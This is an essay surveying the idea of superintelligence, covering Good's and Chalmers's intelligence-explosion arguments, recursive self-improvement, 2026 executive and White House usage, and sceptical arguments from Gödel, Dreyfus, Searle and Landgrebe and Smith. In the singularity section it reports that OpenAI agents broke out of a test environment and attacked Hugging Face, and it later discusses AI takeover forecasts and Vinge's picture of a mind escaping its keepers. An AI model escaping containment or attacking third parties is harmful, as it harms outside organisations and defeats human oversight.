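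**Companies wanted a goal beyond AGI.** In a footnote to its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI said it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". It was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it chose to prepare for the harder case. Altman's later reason was more about ambition. In December 2024 he guessed, as quoted in Time, that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and would "matter much less". A month later he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence.

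There may also have been a legal reason to talk less about AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* describes an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. Any effect of this agreement on vocabulary is speculation. OpenAI also kept the older goal. Its anniversary post *Ten years* (December 2025) still described the company as on a path "toward AGI".

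Bostrom's reasons explain the title of one book, and the companies' reasons date from about ten years later. Since the steepest rise in press coverage also came later, the companies probably did more than Bostrom to make the word common, although they took it from a debate he had shaped.

### "Singularity" comes back

In June 2025, when "superintelligence" was already well established, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" and used "singularity" for the period of change he said its work was bringing about.

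The singularity Altman described is very mild. People are amazed by each new thing that AI can do, soon take it for granted and start to wonder about the next. He expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He described progress as one smooth curve, which is closer to Kurzweil than to Vinge. Nothing can return or send a signal from beyond the event horizon of a black hole, so Altman was using the phrase "event horizon" loosely when he described life on the other side.

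Other executives followed. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that in May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other recent advances. Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

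The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, objected that none of these executives had defined the word. The Week reports that he argued that technological growth had not escaped human control, that people could still switch the systems off, and that no singularity would happen this decade. He wrote on his blog that the word usually means a step beyond AGI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he called the idea that AI had already passed that point "laughable". He pointed to ten tasks he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, on which an AGI should match the best human experts. They include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery.

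Marcus is largely right about the definitions. Altman had at least described what he meant, but as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people can use his account to treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is hard to think of any news from an AI company that would count against his account.

The off switch is a weaker argument because it concerns whether people have lost control, and Good's intelligence explosion could in principle begin while they still had it. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. These facts are a good reason to doubt that the attack was the start of machine independence, but they are little evidence of how fast AI is improving AI.

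In his reply, Bostrom addressed that question more directly. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but noted that current systems could not keep learning as they worked, so using one was like having a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also took the black hole comparison more seriously than Altman had. Someone who falls into a black hole, he said, notices no change when crossing the event horizon or afterwards. If the singularity is like that, Altman is no better placed than anyone else to say that we have crossed the event horizon.

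The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people would be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he said, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is not evidence that we are. Altman had made the same observation in *The Gentle Singularity* to reassure readers that living through the singularity would feel manageable. Seth's use of it is better because it removes a reason for thinking that 2026 was special.

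### The White House and "Super Intelligence"

American officials adopted the newer term in the autumn of 2026, usually writing it as two capitalised words. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord was voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

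A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with President Xi, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of it, but their own statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

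None of this is evidence that superintelligence exists or is close. Auditors and board committees supervise companies that already sell AI, and the accord would make as much sense if nobody ever built an intellect that met Bostrom's definition. In these titles, "super intelligence" seems to mean little more than very advanced AI, which may be why Chinese officials could write "AI" and still agree to the same talks.

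### A weaker word, and a name for the process

Some people who worry about AI risk now complain that "superintelligence" is losing its meaning, as "singularity" did. They see others apply it to systems that beat most people at some tasks, such as coding, but fail at others, a standard that the chess computer Deep Blue also met.

One proposal is to stop defending the meaning of "superintelligence" and to use "overwhelming superintelligence" for the more dangerous thing, an AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. Supporters of the new name argue that the meaning of a clumsy name is easier to protect because nobody will want to use it in an advertisement. Critics reply that an AI's ability to overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. One critic prefers "takeover-capable AI" because a machine could take over without being vastly cleverer than everyone, as some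 human conquerors have. Others would rather keep "superintelligence" for what Bostrom meant by it.

The complaint has some force, but the word was never as precise as it suggests. Bostrom already mentioned weak and strong kinds in 1998. OpenAI's 2023 forecast described systems that exceed experts "in most domains", a lower standard than Bostrom's "virtually all". A claim that superintelligence is near can therefore mean different things, depending on which standard the writer has in mind.

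When people mean the process rather than the machine, they increasingly say "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Unlike "singularity", the term allows for degrees. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were already using AI tools to help create better AI. He called this a "larval version" of RSI because no system was rewriting its own code unaided. Bostrom's claim of "first stirrings" is similarly partial.

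The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can also be used loosely. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that a time when AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself is "slowly arriving", but added that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint. Someone who announces that RSI has begun may mean only that engineers now write their code with AI.

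## The case that superintelligence will follow from human-level machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper of more than fifty pages that is mostly about meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells. The idea was not entirely new. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all, and would at some stage take control. Good himself had described the explosion in 1959, before he gave it a name. But the 1965 version is the one that later writers cite, and it runs as follows:

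1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth is open to question, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then such a machine is within reach of human designers, and a designer who surpasses them should be able to make a better one. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The argument doesn't establish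 how much better each machine would be than the last, and most of the later debate is about that.

Another gap lies between outperforming any one person and outperforming an industry. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but nobody builds an advanced AI system alone. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still be less productive than the thousands who built it. Enthusiasts usually reply that its owner could run thousands of copies.

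### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion can see which premise they have to deny. He writes "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to each of his premises:

1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
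3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a defeater prevents it.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and such a simulation is a human-level AI. He judges intelligence only by behaviour here, so the simulation need not be conscious.

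The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. One could object that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers also conceded that every method of building AI had proved surprisingly difficult, but he still thought the balance of considerations clearly favoured the view that human-level AI is possible.

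The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Similarly, making an already accurate brain simulation more accurate won't make it more intelligent, although engineers might run it faster or use it to learn how intelligence works.

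Chalmers expected ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or let a learning process run for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so his second premise looks better now than it did in 2010. These models first learn by predicting human writing, which might hold them near the level of the people who wrote it. In a later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This stage does not have the same limit, because a model can succeed in a way that no person has tried.

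Chalmers saw little reason to accept two other possible objections, that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that there is no easy way to get from human intelligence to something greater.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's argument again, set out as a chain of machines. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and every machine in the chain can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount. After enough steps there will be a superintelligence.

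The argument works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption. He suggests it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to an increase of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

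Constant and diminishing returns lead to very different results. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original system. If the gain starts at 10 percent but halves each time, there is no explosion, because even though every machine designs a more intelligent one, none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original.

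Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only over, say, a hundred steps. He also admits that much depends on how we measure intelligence. If intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

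Chalmers offers little positive evidence that the thesis is true, a complaint Thorstad makes about both him and Bostrom. He did point this weakness out to his critics, and in his reply two years later he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is one measurable thing. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself, so that machines with more of it are proportionately better at making machines with more still. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

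### What could stop it

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. He does not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem with the argument was that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. That may well be a reason not to expect one, but it doesn't refute any of the three premises, since extinction is clearly a defeater.

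Chalmers remarked that a lack of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and that the choice would not matter much for his purposes. The choice matters more now, because people who doubt that a runaway is coming often argue that AI research will run short of chips, electricity or money. If such a shortage counts as a defeater, they can accept everything Chalmers claims and still expect no intelligence explosion.

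### Why the human level is no ceiling

Enthusiasts regard the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale of intelligence. The human brain had to fit in a skull that could pass through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and be made of living cells. There was also no selection pressure to make people better at designing machines. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one as soon as we were able to.

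Vinge argued that animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines able to run the same kind of mental trial at much higher speed would bring an equally radical change.

Bostrom's book also gives figures for the physical advantages that electronics has over the brain:

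| | Human brain | Electronics | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one element | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second | 10 million times |
| Speed of signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, for optical links | At least 2.5 million times |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | As many processors as a building can hold | No fixed limit |

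Billions of neurons work at the same time, whereas a processor core does only a few things at once and may need a great many cycles to imitate one neuron. These ratios therefore do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. They show that there is a lot of room to improve on the brain, but not how much of it engineers can use.

The advantages of software may matter more in practice. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five items in working memory, while engineers can add to a machine's memory. Every child has to learn to read from scratch, but engineers can copy a trained program, with everything it has learned, in minutes. They can also change a copy, test it and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain. In a remark included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good gives machines the advantage in speed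 and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. Being able to copy and edit whole minds is a larger advantage than either of those, and it doesn't require an especially fast machine.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group, and it would do best on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals. Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually build the others, so it may not matter much which comes first.

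The first two forms are the easiest part of the case to accept because they need only machines at about the human level and faster or more numerous processors. Most people imagine quality superintelligence when they hear the word "superintelligence", but the neuron figures are hardly evidence for it, since faster components do not by themselves produce better ideas.

### Four years to infinity

The most dramatic version of the case is a calculation that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed into a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that machines as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so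 on. In calendar years:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

The sum approaches four years but never exceeds it, even with infinitely many doublings. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are a million times faster and two minutes remain. Chalmers adds that if each new machine were also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

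Nobody thinks this could literally happen, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. Chalmers argues that the process might still bring machines to those limits, which are probably far above the speed of the human brain. The example's other assumptions are all more troublesome than its neglect of physical limits.

A more doubtful assumption is that each doubling takes the same two years of work. If the easy improvements come first and the work required also doubles each time, the machines' extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two calendar years, much as it did when people were doing the research.

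The example also treats all the work as thinking. Suppose the machines have to wait six months after every design for a factory to make the new chips. A faster mind can't shorten that wait, so the intervals become 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and so on, and never fall below six months. Speed would eventually double about twice a year, but it would never become infinite. This is one reason people who expect an explosion now emphasise software.

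Yudkowsky used figures for the computers of 1996 and the power of the human brain, and got a date of 2021. He later marked the essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument. The wrong date doesn't refute the calculation, which starts only when machines match human researchers, but it does show that the calculation is little help in predicting when they will.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's book replaces the fixed two years with a formula that allows the difficulty to change:

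rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimisation power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. If both double, the rate of improvement stays the same.

At first, people do all the work of improving the system. As the system gets better, it does more of this work itself, until it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, rises at least as fast.

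Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low at the critical time. A machine that had just learned to read well could take in most of what people have written, and its owners could buy more processors for it, so he thought a slow transition was improbable. In his review of the book, Goertzel notes that many of the AI experts in the surveys Bostrom cited expected a significant gap between human-level and radically superhuman machines. Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that the gap was more likely to be years than decades.

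The formula is useful because people who disagree can use it to identify which quantity they disagree about. But it is closer to a definition than to evidence, because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to see how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Someone who thinks AI research is getting harder can use the same formula to predict that progress will level off. Researchers who now fit growth equations to AI progress are trying to estimate Bostrom's two quantities numerically.

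### Kurzweil's trend

Kurzweil's argument doesn't need a machine that redesigns itself. He argues that technology as a whole accelerates, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. His best evidence is that the amount of calculation a thousand dollars buys rose roughly exponentially through the twentieth century, while engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved quickly and then levelled off, but by then another was taking over, so a series of S-shaped curves added up to one long exponential. He extended the curve past his estimate of the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI in 2029. By 2045, he wrote, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

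The computing trend continued long after 2005, but it is a trend in hardware. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Kurzweil argued that scientists would learn the software by scanning and imitating the brain, but Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found Kurzweil's dates for that overoptimistic. The computing trend later mattered in another way, as developers found that language models became more capable when trained with more computation, without anyone having to copy a brain.

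Kurzweil also claims, much less convincingly, that acceleration goes back billions of years. He plots milestones such as the origin of life, the first mammals, the printing press and the computer, and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Critics object that he chooses the milestones. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, as Goertzel quotes it, has a similar list: the first self-copying molecule, the growth of hominid brains, modern humans, civilisation, the printing press and the computer. It leaves out the first animals, writing and the steam engine. Adding these and dropping others could make the gaps look less regular.

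Kurzweil replied that the pattern also appears in lists compiled by other people, including encyclopaedias. This supports his case only if those people do not share a bias, and encyclopaedia editors are as likely to be biased as anyone else. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who noticed a similar pattern himself, warned that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which could create an illusion of acceleration.

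### Patel's argument from mathematics

The arguments so far date from before language models could do useful research. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases his case on what AI systems had done by November 2026 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

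His main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 models began to solve open problems, and OpenAI announced that one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

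Patel's explanation is that mathematical proofs can be checked, so a model can attempt a huge number of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Programs can also be checked, by running tests. He argues that AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a new training recipe produces a better model.

The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that although AI systems are starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept is often worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want methods that work, even if nobody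 understands them.

His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which "Attention Is All You Need" introduced in 2017. Many people already knew that attention, its main component, was good for passing information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent machine that knew all the related literature might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

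That example benefits from hindsight. We now know which ideas from 2015 belonged together, but a machine working in 2015 would have had to try many combinations that led nowhere. This isn't a fatal objection, because such machines are good at trying combinations. But AI research may be much slower to check than mathematics, even if it is just as checkable. Checking a proof takes little computation, whereas checking a training recipe means training a model, and a recipe that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

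### What Patel grants his critics

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, partly because they lack basic abilities needed to learn on the job. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He replies that his argument requires progress only in AI research, which is in effect his candidate for Chalmers's self-amplifying ability. Machines that excelled at AI research could make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, and the resulting systems would be more generally capable.

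Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to define the measure a machine is supposed to improve. If the measure is bad, the machine will learn to score well without getting better at what people wanted. She thinks that turning vague goals into measures machines can't game is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. In the first stage of training, developers test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and that score is what they are trying to improve. He suggests other measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images.

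He also grants that data is a big part of progress. In a study he funded, a Princeton student compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Patel thinks this supports his argument, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-generated text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so machines that replace them could do it too.

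This is a good answer for the first stage of training. Wu's objection is stronger in the later stage, where developers have to define success at tasks such as giving sound legal advice or editing a video well. Patel's conclusion depends on those tasks because he predicts AIs that match the best human experts in every field, and success in most fields is harder to check than a proof.

That prediction is also for something less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance. Patel expects machines to advance rapidly from that level to superintelligence, but accepting this again requires the proportionality thesis or something close to it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Patel's essay with the work of Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

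### Hope and alarm

People who accept this case disagree about whether to welcome superintelligence. Good opens his paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He also calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the passage only up to that condition.

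Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent machine under control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and whether they would find a way out within a few years of their own time. He considered human extinction possible, but he also imagined a golden age in which people lived as long as the universe allowed. Kurzweil expects something like that golden age. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would very probably be disastrous unless its makers met extremely specific conditions, so he thinks even a small chance of its arriving soon deserves attention.

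The division was just as wide in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. They also disagreed about how well such machines would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem pretty nice.

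## The case that machines cannot match the human mind

Good and Chalmers both start from a machine of about human ability. If nobody can build one, their argument for a runaway growth in intelligence fails at its first step. Several philosophers and scientists think they can show that nobody can. They go further than critics such as LeCun and Marcus, who doubt only that language models will reach the human level.

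*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats the disagreement over whether non-biological intelligence is possible as philosophical rather than technical. That is largely right, but some of the arguments rest on theorems, and other people can check whether those theorems apply to minds.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements about whole numbers that the system cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, so exact that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. A computer program that prints out truths of arithmetic amounts to a formal system.

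He did this by constructing one. He gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turns claims about what the system can prove into claims about numbers. He then built a statement, G, that amounts to "the system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also verify by arithmetic that a proof of G exists, and so prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

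Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. He claimed that for any machine that supposedly matches a human mathematician, the mathematician can work out a sentence, G, that the machine can't prove, and see that it is true. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the stronger machine has its own G. Penrose has defended a version of the argument, aimed only at computers, since the late 1980s.

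Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates the argument and sets out what it assumes:

- An idealised mathematician never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or can at least trust each particular system in question.
- The mathematician can follow the reasoning that leads from the system's reliability to the truth of G.
- One fixed machine has to account for all of a person's mathematical ability, with no switching to a stronger machine along the way.

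The problem is the assumption about reliability. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, but by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove its own consistency. So the mathematician can outdo the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent.

It is easy enough to know that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But this machine reproduces everything the mathematician can do, so to know that it is consistent, the mathematician would have to know that their own mathematical thinking is consistent. Nobody can establish that, and even careful logicians have missed contradictions. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found one in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic. The mathematician would also need a complete description of the machine to write down its Gödel sentence. So for all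 anyone knows, people are in the same position as the machine, and each of us has a Gödel sentence that we cannot recognise as true.

A defender of Lucas can restrict the argument to an ideal mathematician who never makes mistakes, but no such person exists, and real people might still be machines. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and a language model that learns, guesses and is sometimes wrong need not be consistent. The theorem also didn't prevent the models of 2026 from solving open problems in mathematics, because those problems had proofs to find.

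### Skill without rules

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could not originate anything. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) counts this as an early expression of today's scepticism. The limit she described becomes a serious difficulty if people don't know how they do most of what they do, because then they can't order a machine to do it.

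The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising the main research programme of early AI, which tried to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), an updated edition of a 1972 book, he argued that experts mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver recites when to change gear, whereas an experienced one changes gear while thinking about something else. Any rule also requires judgement about when it applies, and rules for that judgement would require judgement too. People have a sense of what matters in a situation, which Dreyfus thought comes from having a body, needs and a human upbringing.

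The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to determine what parts of one's knowledge are relevant to a given situation. In general this is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets bigger. But as Guerzhoy notes, Fodor does not claim that people always solve it exactly, and a machine that used approximate solutions would do no worse than people.

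Much of Dreyfus's objection does not apply to trained neural networks. Nobody writes their rules, and their developers cannot say what they have learned, just as a cyclist cannot explain how to balance. AlphaZero judges chess positions in a similar way. So Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he attacked, and later engineers succeeded partly by giving up the method he criticised.

In 1992, Dreyfus accepted that his objection to rule-based AI did not apply to neural networks. But he doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they handle everyday language much better than one would expect from his argument.

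*Watson Still Can't Think* (Kelly and Dreyfus, 2011) also gave Dreyfus's response to the victory of IBM's computer Watson over two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. During the match, Watson had answered "Toronto" in a category called "U.S. Cities", a mistake no human contestant would have made. This illustrates well what Dreyfus meant by lacking a sense of what is relevant. But Watson won easily, so a machine can lack that sense and still beat people who have it.

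The objection remains stronger for work that people learn by doing, where current systems are weak. Bostrom's brilliant recruit, for whom it is always the first day at the job, illustrates the kind of weakness Dreyfus described. Still, if intelligence requires a body, engineers can build robots. Requiring physical experience would make superintelligence slower and more expensive to reach, because a robot can't practise in the world as quickly as AlphaZero practised chess.

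### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes in reply and passes them back. The rule book is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

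The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole (the man, the book and his notes) might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man would then contain a system that understands Chinese, while he himself does not. Philosophers still disagree about this.

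The disagreement doesn't matter much for superintelligence, because Searle grants from the start that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would. If a better rule book produced answers that included physics no living physicist could have worked out, the man would understand no more than before, and Searle's argument would be just as strong. The argument is about whether anything in the room understands, which matters a great deal if we want to know whether a machine has experiences. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves that question open.

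Searle accepted that some machines could think. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes his remark that our bodies, with our brains, are machines. He thought an artificial device could understand as we do if it reproduced the relevant physical powers of the brain and didn't merely run a program.

### Minds as complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, make the most sweeping claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that mathematics makes a machine of human or greater intelligence impossible. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport, who teaches at the same university as Smith, sets out their argument at length, and it comes down to this:

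1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To do that, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is superintelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can capture in equations. According to a restatement of the argument, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), complex systems evolve, respond to their context and have no stable set of possible states. The claim is about mathematics, not computing power, so faster chips would make no difference.

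The restatement rests formally on the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. Roughly speaking, a process is ergodic if a long enough record of it is representative of everything it does. Rolling a die is ergodic, since ten thousand past rolls are an excellent guide to the next ten thousand. A conversation isn't, because the speakers change their aims and create new contexts as they talk. If so, transcripts of old conversations are not a fair sample of future ones, and a program that learns from them is learning from the wrong data. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already used dialogue to reach the same conclusion, arguing that AGI requires a program that implements a mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and that no such model can exist.

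They also argue that small errors would soon make a simulated brain diverge from the brain it copied. As *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* explains, scientists often can't solve the equations for such systems exactly and have to approximate, while tiny differences at the start lead to big differences later. But a real brain that started the day in a slightly different state would diverge too, and the person would be no less intelligent. Predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday requires this kind of accuracy, but building a machine of similar ability doesn't.

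Rapaport puts the main objection to the argument that machines cannot match the human mind in terms of emulation and simulation. An emulation does what a person does in the same way, whereas a simulation only has to get the same results. Most AI researchers, he writes, are content with simulation, and they only have to get within the range of human ability. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Machines already outperform people without any model of how people do it, as AlphaZero does at chess.

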